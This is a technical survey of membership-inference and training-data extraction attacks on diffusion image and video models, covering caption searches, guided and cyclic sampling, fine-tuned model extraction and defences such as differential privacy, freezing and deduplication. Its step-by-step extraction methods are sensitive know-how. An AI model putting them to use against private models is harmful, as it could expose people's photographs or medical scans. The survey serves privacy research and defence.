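Membership tests do badly on the original Stable Diffusion. Rao and colleagues ran five tests on version 1.5, with MS-COCO photographs as held-out images, and got AUCs between 49% and 56%. No test found more than 2.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Liang and You's results with held-out LAION images were just as close to guessing. But the attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered near-copies of a few training images from Stable Diffusion. Most of those images appeared many times in the training data.

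These findings are compatible because an AUC is an average over images. Suppose a model trains on 100 million images, memorises 100 of them completely and treats the rest exactly like images it never saw. A test that detects all 100 perfectly and guesses about the others has an AUC of 50.00005%. In practice, researchers would see no effect, since a random sample of 2,500 members, the number both teams used, would have only a one in 400 chance of containing any of the 100.

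Duplication explains how a few images can be so exposed. If a training set contains 1,000 copies of a picture, the model trains on that picture 1,000 times in one pass through the data. The copies also multiply the picture's weight by 1,000 in the formula for the ideal denoiser. Saying that the model trained on each image once is then true only if each copy counts as a separate image.

Averages over reconstruction attempts can be just as misleading. Salem and colleagues point out that a limit on how often an attacker can reconstruct a randomly chosen record still allows two particular records to leak every time, if the challenger rarely picks them. To protect those two records, the limit has to hold for a record the attacker chooses.

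Rao and colleagues' claim does hold for a single extracted image, because a near-copy is good evidence that the model trained on the original, at least when chance can't explain the resemblance. Levi and Dagan likewise note that a reconstruction attack establishes membership for every example it outputs. But the attack can't show whether the model trained on the images it fails to output. As a membership test, extraction from Stable Diffusion would have a tiny true-positive rate and, with a strict enough definition of a copy, very few false positives.

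An auditor can't use a near-chance AUC on a membership test to rule out extraction. A high AUC doesn't show that extraction is possible either, since the tester supplied every image. To assess the risk of extraction, the auditor should look for duplicates in the training set and test the most repeated pictures separately from the random sample.

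## Searching for training images in practice

Published extraction attacks get their candidate images from the generator, either by filtering many ordinary outputs or by steering generation towards likely copies.

### Generating and filtering

Nasr and colleagues established the usual method with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had trained on 160 million captioned images. They expected the model to memorise duplicated images first, so they began by looking for duplicates. Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a network that summarises an image as 512 numbers, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their summaries were very similar. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images.

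Two runs with the same caption but different starting noise should normally give different pictures, so if many runs give almost the same picture, the model has probably memorised it. To filter the generations for each caption, the researchers linked every pair of near-identical images and looked for a clique, a group in which every image is linked to every other. They counted the picture as memorised if the clique had at least ten images. Looking for single matching pairs gave more false alarms.

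Comparing whole images didn't work well, because pictures with the same grey background counted as similar. The researchers therefore cut each image into 16 square tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

To check the finds, they compared them with the training images, using the distance

√(Σ(a_i − b_i)² / d)

where a_i and b_i are corresponding pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The search recovered 94 training images to within 0.15, and 109 when the researchers judged by eye. (They put the extra finds at 13, which would make 107.) When they ranked the cliques by how closely their images matched, they could pick out 50 memorised images without a false alarm. Going far enough down the ranking to include every copy still left more than half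 of the flagged images genuine.

An ordinary membership test would have been a poor filter here. Each of the 94 images came from a clique of ten or more generations, so the 175 million generations included at least 940 copies. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 1.75 million other generations.

### Duplicates and outliers

The search needed only finished images from the model, but the researchers also needed the training set, both to choose the captions and to confirm the matches. Someone attacking a private model would usually have neither the captions nor a list of duplicated images.

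Even with this help, only about one caption in 3,700 led to a copy. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. The search did not cover less duplicated images, so it can't show how often they leak.

Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract unusual training images, ranking each image by its average CLIP distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours. They found no copies of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's outputs. They tried 500 with Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training set. Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. The researchers think Imagen reproduced more because it was larger than Stable Diffusion and had trained for longer on fewer images.

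### A million CIFAR-10 images

The same team trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated 65,536 images from each, or 1,048,576 in total. These models take no captions, so the researchers compared every generated image directly with the training set. They describe this as a check on what the models had memorised rather than an attack.

A fixed distance threshold mostly picked out blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images. The researchers therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. For example, a generated car 0.07 from one training image and about 0.2 from the other 49 would score about 0.7. A blue sky 0.06 from dozens of training images would score about 2, although its nearest match is closer.

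With this measure, the researchers identified 1,280 memorised images, or about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. Using 16 models probably raised the total, since each may memorise different images. When they instead generated about a million images from a single public model, they found 232 copies with Ho and colleagues' model and 301 with one from OpenAI. Five public GANs each produced between 49 and 150 copies.

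Some images seem easier to memorise, whatever the model. A GAN that the team trained had memorised 361 images, of which 244 were also among the 1,280. The overlap expected by chance was about ten.

Duplication explains only part of the memorisation. The researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, retrained and generated another 2²⁰ images. The number of memorised images fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expect deduplication to help more with models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication.

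### Completing a partly known image

An attacker who already has part of an image has much less to search. The image-completion experiment described earlier still required control of the denoising process, to make the output agree with the known half, and noise predictions, to compute the loss that ranks the completions, so access to finished images alone would not have been enough.

In one example, with 60% of a bird picture hidden, the target model's loss alone was only weakly related to how closely a completion matched the original. Dividing it by the second model's loss strengthened the relationship, because this removed completions that would have a low loss under any model. The division made no significant difference when the target had not trained on the picture.

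Completing partial images has recovered more training images from generators that build images from tokens. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave such models part of a tokenised ImageNet picture and let them generate the rest. They recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30 (2.1 billion parameters), 36 from RAR-XXL and five from MAR-H, which uses a small diffusion model to produce its tokens.

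Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that their attack needed only 5,000 generations, whereas the search of Stable Diffusion took 175 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because their attack began with part of each image and the Stable Diffusion attack began with a caption. Their membership results are better evidence that the models they attacked leak more than diffusion models. Their best test found 94.57% of members at 1% FPR, while comparable attacks on diffusion models found 6.38%.

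### Steering generation with a membership score

Instead of testing images after generating them, an attacker can use the membership score during generation. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, do this with PIA, the two-query test. At a given step, they estimate the clean image x̂_0 from the noise prediction, compute its PIA score R, and turn the score into a rough probability of membership:

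p = 1 / (1 + exp((R − τ) / φ))

Here τ is the threshold and φ sets how sharply p changes around it. They then replace the noise prediction with

ε̂(x_t, t) − s · σ_t · ∇ log p

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image x_t, and s sets the strength of the push. The sampler therefore moves towards images that PIA would classify as members.

The first results included images with poor detail that PIA wrongly classified as training images. Such errors are to be expected when a search optimises a membership score. To reduce them, Mei and colleagues average the gradient over four altered versions of the estimated image, which they recolour, resize, shift or partly blank out. An image then has to look like a member in several versions at once.

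They report recovering hundreds of images within 131,072 (2¹⁷) generations, with a higher success rate than unguided generation. Each guided step needs extra passes through the denoiser, so to save time they guide only some steps and let several images share the early part of the process.

This attack requires more than grey-box access because it needs gradients through the denoiser. An attacker with only noise predictions could estimate the gradients by making small changes to the input, as DIME does to measure crowding, but would need many more queries.

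### Searching without captions

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a search that starts from any image or from pure noise. Each cycle adds a chosen amount of noise, denoises the result completely and passes it to the next cycle. If the image stays the same for hundreds or thousands of cycles, the researchers inspect it as a possible copy of a training image. The search requires no captions or gradients.

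The amount of noise determines what the search finds. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, low noise led to blank images or simple patterns, more noise led to company logos and "image unavailable" placeholders, and even more led to product photographs and furnished rooms. In one run of 10,000 cycles, the process stayed on a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white sofa. Online shops use both rooms as templates, pasting different artworks onto the wall. Earlier research had independently traced both to duplicated training images.

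Stability does not reliably indicate memorisation. The blank images are stable without being memorised, and memorised images can be unstable. Sharma and Martiniani used captions to generate five images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorised, then removed the caption and ran another 1,000 cycles. Two of the images survived in four runs out of five, one survived in a single run, and two never survived. A search without captions could easily miss those last two.

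Each cycle in the run with the two rooms used about 43 of the sampler's 50 steps, so the whole run took roughly 430,000 passes through the denoiser. All the experiments together took less than 1,000 hours on a single GPU. The researchers didn't measure what share of the memorised images their method finds, so its compute per image can't be compared with that of the caption search.

In 2023, Webster found that some captions make a model reproduce a memorised image after a single denoising step. An attacker can therefore screen captions without generating hundreds of full images from each, but still needs a list of likely captions.

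### Personalised models

Many people fine-tune a public model on a few pictures of an object or an artist's work and share the result online. An attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with its base. Joseph and Hoshen's membership test was so effective because it also used both a fine-tuned model and its base.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, treat the fine-tuned model as a blend of the base model and the new images. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the model a fraction λ of the way towards an ideal denoiser for those images. Then

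ε̂_tuned = (1 − λ) · ε̂_base + λ · ε̂_new

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the ideal denoiser's prediction:

ε̂_new = ε̂_tuned + (1/λ − 1) · (ε̂_tuned − ε̂_base)

If the base model predicts 0.2 for some value, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.5, and λ is 1/3, then the estimate is 1.1. The attacker generates images from these estimates, which exaggerate whatever fine-tuning changed. When the attacker knows the training caption, they give it to the fine-tuned model but not to the base model.

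Wu and colleagues call the method FineXtract. They generated 50 images for each training image, grouped similar ones and kept the most central image from each group. They then used a network built to detect copies to measure how similar these images were to the training images, and counted a similarity above 0.7 as a strict match and above 0.6 as a loose match. The table gives the share of training images recovered. DreamBooth fine-tunes most of the model, while LoRA trains only small added layers.

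| Training images | Fine-tuning | FineXtract, strict | FineXtract, loose | Without the base model, strict | Without the base model, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per artist | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% | 3% | 11% |
| Paintings, 10 per artist | LoRA | 1% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% | 15% | 36% |
| Objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | LoRA | 4% | 18% | 1% | 5% |
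| Models shared on Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% | 4% | 20% |
| Models shared on Hugging Face | LoRA | 2% | 11% | 0% | 4% |

The abstract reports a recovery rate of "about 20%" in most cases, which fits the loose threshold much better than the strict one. For objects, a loose match may also be a new picture of the same object, such as a teapot, rather than a copy of a particular photograph. Testing held-out photographs of the same objects would show how often this happens.

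The attacker is assumed to know the captions and the number of training images. The shared models are the most realistic test, but there were only ten, chosen because their training images were available for checking.

### Video models

In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the caption method to video. They found the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned videos, and used 500 of the captions of these clips as prompts. They counted a generated video as memorised if any frame closely matched a frame from a training video.

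By this measure, 20.2% of the videos from LaVie were memorised, as were 18.0% from ModelScope and just under 4% from each of two versions of VideoCrafter. These captions were the ones most likely to cause copying, so the figures don't apply to ordinary prompts. A fifth model, RaMViD, which takes no captions and was trained on a small collection, copied training frames in 45% of 1,000 videos.

The video generator ModelScope was built on Stable Diffusion. When Chen and colleagues gave it captions that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorised, 15.4% of its videos contained a copy of a training image. Further training on video had not removed the images that the original model memorised. Someone auditing a video generator therefore needs to know which image model it was built on.

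### Testing how exposed a known image is

A developer who holds the training set can use it to guide the search for copies. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (Hasegawa and Yasuda, 2025) estimates how likely a given training image is to appear. The method uses a version of the sampler that adds no random noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. A training image is easy to reproduce if a large region of starting noises leads to near-copies of it.

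To estimate the size of this region, they place a few points very close to the image and run the sampler backwards, from image to noise. The further the points spread apart, the larger the region. With x⁽⁰⁾ as the image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ as its neighbours, the score is

Σ_t Σ_k log(‖x⁽ᵏ⁾_(t+1) − x⁽⁰⁾_(t+1)‖ / ‖x⁽ᵏ⁾_t − x⁽⁰⁾_t‖)

After each step, they move the neighbours back to their original distance and keep their directions perpendicular.

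On a model deliberately overfitted to 64 CIFAR-10 images and their mirror images, the average score was 594 for training images and 373 for others. With 100 neighbours, these scores mean distances grew about 380-fold in a typical direction for training images and 42-fold for others. On a more normally trained model, the 1,280 images from the earlier study scored higher on average than 1,280 others. Some plain images not among those from the earlier study also scored highly.

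The full calculation takes about 101,000 queries per image, but Hasegawa and Yasuda found that one neighbour and one step, which would take about two queries, were enough to separate the averages of the two groups. A difference in averages doesn't show that the short version can identify individual images. The labels also came from other models, which may have memorised different images. The researchers have not yet tested the method on latent diffusion models.

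### Finding a person instead of an image

Someone worried that a company trained a model on their face may not know which photograph it used. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), Vora, Krishnan and colleagues test whether a model was trained on any photograph of a given person. They take several photographs of the person, cover parts of the face, add noise and measure how well and how consistently the model reconstructs them. With eight photographs per person, the test was right 92% of the time on a latent diffusion model trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs, and 78% of the time on one trained on CelebA.

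The description of the experiment is inconsistent, which leaves some doubt about these figures. One passage allows the same person to appear in both the training and held-out sets, while another says the sets have no people in common. The test is meaningful only if no one appears in both.

Vora and colleagues also report a data extraction attack with a success rate of up to 91.6%. It starts from a photograph of the target person, generates 100 variations and groups them into ten. The attack succeeds if at least one of the ten looks like a training image. Since the attacker supplied the person's face, this is a much weaker result than recovering an unknown photograph. A useful control would be to run the attack on people the model never trained on and count the matches.

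### What access these searches need

A sampler is built from noise predictions, so an attacker with grey-box access who knows the noise schedule can run the whole generation process, stop it partway or combine predictions from two models. With a latent model, the attacker also needs the decoder to turn the results into images.

| Method | What the attacker starts with | What the model must provide |
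|---|---|---|
| Caption search, for images or videos | Captions of duplicated training examples | Finished outputs |
| CIFAR-10 search | The training set, for checking | Finished images |
| Image completion on a diffusion model | Part of the image and a second model | Noise predictions |
| Cyclic denoising | Any image, or noise | Partial noising and denoising |
| FineXtract | The base model and usually the caption | Noise predictions |
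| MGE | A membership threshold | Noise predictions and gradients |
| Completion on a token-based model | Part of the tokenised image | The remaining tokens |

Some of these researchers assume more access than their method uses. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads the fine-tuned model, but the guidance needs only noise predictions. The attacker does need the weights if the caption is unknown, because the method recovers part of it from changes in one of the model's layers.

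Sharma and Martiniani say their attack doesn't apply directly to services that return only finished images. An image-to-image service can roughly reproduce one cycle of the attack, but it converts the result to pixels each time, and a full run would take 10,000 requests. Even the 2026 attacks on Stable Diffusion used versions 1.4 and 1.5, so their results are weak evidence of how much newer models leak.

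### What still blocks a general search

Most training images are probably not stored in the model, so a search can't find them. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, so the model can store a few images in detail but not most of them.

A search can also miss images that the model has memorised. With 500 generations per caption and a minimum clique of ten, an image has to appear in about 2% of generations to have an even chance of detection. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 3%. The 94 images recovered from Stable Diffusion are therefore a minimum count of the images it memorised. An attacker without captions would have to search a far larger range of outputs.

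Confirming that a generated image copies a training image is harder when the training set is private. Sharma and Martiniani used reverse image search, which works for shop photographs but not for hospital scans that were never online. An outsider who generates a realistic brain scan may be unable to tell whether it shows a real patient. Comparing it with other real scans isn't conclusive, since Dar and colleagues found that some held-out scans also passed for copies.

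Noise predictions can provide some evidence of memorisation. In a model that takes captions, a memorised caption tends to change the prediction unusually strongly. Chen and colleagues used the difference between predictions with and without the caption to separate memorised videos from others. The AUC was 0.892 after one denoising step and 0.978 when they averaged the difference over all 50. The method needs no training set, though setting a threshold still takes labelled examples.

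Ordinary membership scores are less reliable here because the model may denoise its own outputs easily, whether or not they are copies of training images. A second model that was not trained on the private data would help, as it did with image completion, but an outsider may not have one.

In latent diffusion models, the autoencoder adds to this difficulty because it weakens the membership scores that an attacker might use to guide a search or check its results. It doesn't prevent copying, since the caption search and cyclic denoising both recovered recognisable training images from Stable Diffusion, a latent model, without using a membership score based on noise predictions.

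## Reducing what queries reveal

A model's owner can limit what callers may ask or train the model so that its answers reveal less. Query limits work for a model that is already trained, but only while the owner controls access to it. Changes to training also protect a model whose weights are public, though they usually take more computation and often make the images worse.

### Restricting the interface

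An owner who returns only finished images, as most commercial services already do, blocks SimA, PIA, SecMI and DIME. Returning just some of the intermediate outputs does much less. Zhu, Grossklags and colleagues (2023), in *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models*, tried this on a model trained on 5,000 CelebA images. Their attacker adds noise to the candidate image x, collects the model's estimates of the clean image at many timesteps, and takes the median of

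‖x̂_0(x_t, t) − x‖²

after dropping the noisiest quarter of the timesteps. The AUC was 100% when the attacker saw every output. It was still 100%, after rounding, when the owner suppressed half or three-quarters of them.

Neighbouring timesteps produce similar outputs, so the median hardly changes when most of the outputs are missing. The models also used 4,000 timesteps by default, so suppressing 75% would leave about 1,000 outputs. The experiment can't show how much suppression would help a model that leaks less, because this one was so overfitted that the attacker had more information than it needed.

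Hiding the noise schedule worked better. When the attacker assumed the wrong schedule, the AUC fell from 100% to 91% on the same model, and from 96% to 65% on a model trained on 20,000 images. But the software offered only two schedules, so a real attacker could try both.

When Zhu and colleagues had access only to the target's finished images, they trained a shadow model on those images and ran the membership test on it instead. With models trained on 5,000 images, the AUC fell from 100% to 82% when the two models had the same architecture and to 77% when they didn't, so the restriction gave only partial protection. Zhu and colleagues also warn that restrictions like this make a service less useful to its customers.

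Limits on the number of queries do little against a two-query test. Suppose a service exposes its denoiser and allows each caller 100 queries a day. The caller can check three images with the 31-query version of DIME, or 50 with the two-query version. The two-query version finds fewer members, so the limit weakens the test but doesn't prevent it. Any limit that lets a caller generate one picture in 50 steps also allows 25 two-query tests. Do and Alabi make this argument for services that charge for each query. A limit does slow someone who wants to check millions of images.

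Once anyone can download the weights, none of these restrictions matters, and the owner can't take the copies back.

Interface restrictions also stop only some extraction attacks. Withholding noise predictions stops FineXtract and image completion, which need them, but not the caption search on Stable Diffusion, which used finished images. A request limit slows a search across many captions, but an attacker who already suspects one caption needs only 500 images, which take 33 seconds at a limit of 150 requests every ten seconds.

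### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the outcome of training. Let D be a training set that includes image x, and D′ the same set without it. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is the privacy budget, not the noise added to an image. Smaller values mean stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

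The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the developer:

1. draws a random batch, giving every image the same chance of inclusion;
2. computes each image's gradient separately, and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C;
3. adds up the gradients, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C;
4. divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.

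Adding or removing one image changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. The developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

The limit on membership tests follows directly from the definition. Choose any test and let S be the set of trained models on which it flags x. Its true-positive rate is the chance of landing in S when x was in the training set, and its false-positive rate is the chance when x was not. Substituting these gives

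TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If the test uses random noise, the inequality holds for each draw and therefore for the average. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's access, so the bound also covers someone who has the weights and knows exactly how the developer trained the model.

The table gives the highest TPR that the guarantee allows when δ is 0.00001.

| ε | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.001% FPR |
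|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 22% |

At ε = 10, the bound is useless at the error rates researchers normally report, but it still rules out a test that catches most members with almost no false alarms. Levi and Dagan's method of recovering data from a long list needs that kind of test. At the earlier example's false-positive rate of one in a hundred million, a test could find at most about 0.02% of members even at ε = 10.

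The same definition directly limits extraction. Suppose a given search would produce a near-copy of x by chance one time in a billion if x were not in the training set. At ε = 10, the search can then succeed at most about three times in 100,000 if x is in the training set. A budget that guarantees little protection against membership tests can therefore still give useful protection against copying a detailed, unusual image.

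This guarantee applies to one record at a time. If a patient contributed three scans, a budget of ε = 1 per scan becomes 3 for the patient, and the limit on the true positive rate at 1% FPR rises from 2.7% to about 20%. For a picture with 100 copies in the training set, the guarantee gives practically no protection.

### Membership tests on privately trained models

Do and Alabi trained four models on 1,000 CelebA images for 500 epochs, one normally and three with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10. They then ran the loss test, PIA, SecMI, SimA and the 11-query version of DIME.

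| Training | AUC, lowest to highest of five tests | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.4% to 86.9% | 22.4% |
| ε = 10 | 48.3% to 52.9% | 1.4% |
| ε = 4 | 48.1% to 51.8% | 1.4% |
| ε = 1 | 50.0% to 52.1% | 1.8% |

Every test fell to near chance, even at ε = 10, where the bound allowed almost perfect detection. The bound covers the worst possible image and the best possible attacker, so ordinary tests often do much worse than it allows.

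The experiment is too small to show more than that. After the researchers set aside half the images for tuning, about 500 members and as many held-out images remained. With samples of that size, chance can easily move an AUC by 3.6 points in either direction, and all 15 results fall within that range. The experiment therefore can't show whether ε = 1 protects better than ε = 10, or rule out a small remaining leak. It also can't show whether a few unusual faces remained exposed, because the tests measure averages.

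These results also don't show that the private models were worth using, because Do and Alabi don't report image quality alongside them. No membership test will identify the training data of a denoiser that has learned very little, and DP-SGD may produce such a denoiser. When Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their CIFAR-10 models in 2023, training failed every time, even with ε around 50. Either clipping the gradients or adding noise was enough to make it fail.

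### The cost in image quality

Private training has improved since then. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) presents FETA-Pro, which trains the model first on blurry averages of many images, then on artificial images that match the collection's overall frequency statistics, and only then on the individual real images with DP-SGD. The developer adds noise to the averages and statistics too, and all three stages count towards the privacy budget.

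The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. Lower scores are better. DPDM is an earlier private diffusion method.

| Dataset | DPDM, ε = 1 | FETA-Pro, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 10 | FETA-Pro, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 206.4 | 120.4 | 110.1 | 69.0 |
| CelebA | 153.9 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 20.0 |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 111.9 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 20.3 |

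Ho and colleagues' model has an FID of 3.2 on CIFAR-10 without privacy. That model is about nine times larger, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, but the private model's FID of 69 is still poor. Privacy reduced image quality less on Camelyon, which has about 300,000 training images, compared with 45,000 for CIFAR-10. The same amount of noise matters less with more images, so a clinic with only a few hundred scans would be affected most.

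Starting from a model trained on public images helps a great deal. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) lists an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 for DP-Diffusion, which starts this way. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that privately training LoRA's small added layers balances privacy and quality better than privately fine-tuning the whole model. In both cases the guarantee covers only the private images.

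FID may also be the wrong measure for an owner who wants synthetic data to train another model. In *DPImageBench* (2025), two private latent diffusion methods had FIDs above 95 on handwritten digits at ε = 10, but classifiers trained on their images were 95.5% and 97.1% accurate.

### When the stated budget is wrong

The guarantee depends on the analysis and code behind it being correct. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a gap in step 4. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum, but the developer then divides that sum by a batch size, which may depend on whether x is in the dataset. Dividing by a slightly different number changes the scale of the noise. An attacker who sees one update with millions of values can estimate that scale precisely, so the leak grows with the size of the model.

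Wang and colleagues audited four implementations, two of them for private image generators, and measured more leakage than the standard analysis permits. Three of the four used Opacus, the library that Do and Alabi also used. The audits used small datasets and an attacker who knew every record and saw individual training updates, so they don't show that a grey-box tester could have found members in Do and Alabi's models. Developers should still report how their code divides the sum, as well as ε. A fixed divisor that doesn't depend on who is in the dataset avoids this leak.

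### Adaptive Diffusion Freezing

Some defences offer no guarantee but cost less in quality. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, published one such method in September. It stops the model from training on every image at every timestep:

1. The developer divides the training images into ten subsets and trains normally for five epochs, recording the loss of each subset at each timestep.
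2. A large drop in loss counts as a sign of memorisation, and gives that combination of subset and timestep a higher chance of being frozen.
3. The developer freezes three of the ten subsets at each timestep. In the main training run, the model ignores the loss on those images at that timestep.

An image that the model skips at timestep 100 may still contribute at timestep 110, and it still learns to denoise at timestep 100 from the other seven subsets.

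The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against SecMI and the gradient-based GSA. Weight decay penalises large weights, Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and distillation trains a second model on filtered outputs from the first.

| Defence | FID | SecMI AUC | GSA AUC | GSA TPR at 1% FPR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 73.7% | 85.8% | 23.9% | 1× |
| Adaptive freezing | 17.7 | 55.3% | 62.2% | 3.4% | 2.4× |
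| DP-SGD | 22.1 | 56.3% | 74.5% | 9.1% | 2.5× |
| Weight decay | 27.2 | 52.1% | 55.9% | 1.4% | 1× |
| Cutout | 29.1 | 66.5% | 63.5% | 2.1% | 1× |
| Distillation | 55.2 | 52.9% | 54.8% | 1.3% | 4.4× |

Freezing removed most of the signal without harming the images. Weight decay and distillation hid members better but clearly reduced image quality. The DP-SGD row represents weak privacy because Guo and colleagues chose settings that kept the FID close to that of the undefended model. By the bound above, a test that finds 9.1% of members at 1% FPR implies an ε of at least about 2.2.

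The protection may be less than the table suggests. In repeat experiments with different random subsets, SecMI's AUC was between 61.1% and 61.7%, not 55.3%, though the two experiments may have frozen different amounts. The warning sign used in step 2 is also weak, because the correlation between the drop in loss and detection by a membership test was only 0.23 across individual training images. On a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3, freezing lowered GSA's AUC only from 68.2% to 65.3%, and SecMI was already near chance without the defence.

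Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker has the list of frozen combinations and uses gradients only from timesteps at which the candidate's subset was active. In the stronger version, the attacker also knows which subset each training image belongs to. Both versions beat ordinary GSA on the defended model, but neither did as well as ordinary GSA on the undefended one.

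The paper doesn't report adapting a grey-box test in the same way, or trying DIME, PIA or SimA. SecMI compares predictions at two nearby timesteps, so freezing either one could disrupt it. A tester who knows this could try several other timesteps and keep the most revealing. The paper also reports no extraction attack. Seven of the ten subsets remain active at each timestep, so a heavily duplicated picture would probably still have copies in training at every timestep, and the results don't suggest that the model would stop reproducing it.

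### Removing duplicates

Deduplication reduced copying by 23% in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, but didn't retrain one to check.

Developers often remove only duplicate images that share a web address and caption, so they miss copies of the same photograph on other websites. Nasr and colleagues recommend comparing the images themselves, by pixel distance or with a network such as CLIP. This takes little compute compared with training a large model, and it also prevents duplicates from undermining a differential privacy guarantee.

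An attacker who knows that the developer removed duplicates would look for unusual images instead. Deduplication would not have protected the three unique images recovered from Imagen.

There is also little reason to expect deduplication to defeat membership tests. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the hardest images to classify were all duplicates, because a model could have trained on an identical copy even when the tested image was held out. Removing the copies reduces this ambiguity and could make the remaining image easier to identify as a training image.

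Stopping training earlier may help more. As one study's CIFAR-10 models improved during training, the share of training images that a shadow-model test identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. An owner who stops before the last small gain in quality may avoid much of that exposure.

### Choosing a defence and checking it

A company that hosts its own model can return only finished images and remove duplicates before training, with little effect on most customers. A clinic that plans to publish its weights has to rely on protections applied during training. If private training makes the generated scans useless, the clinic can keep the weights and answer requests itself, release only a checked set of generated scans, or release nothing. Adaptive freezing could reduce the risk further, but it is not a substitute for a privacy guarantee.

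The owner can also measure leakage with canaries, artificial images that they add to the training set for this purpose. Nasr and colleagues generated a pool of random-noise images, trained on some of them, and checked whether those had unusually low losses compared with the rest. The result, called exposure, is

log₂(size of the pool) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among 1,024 has an exposure of 10, the maximum in the experiment. Some canaries reached this maximum after appearing in the training set only twice.

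This check needs only one trained model, so it is practical to repeat after each change to the defences. But random noise looks nothing like a brain scan, and a low loss doesn't show that the model will output a copy. The owner should therefore also generate images from the most duplicated and most unusual training captions and compare them with the training set.
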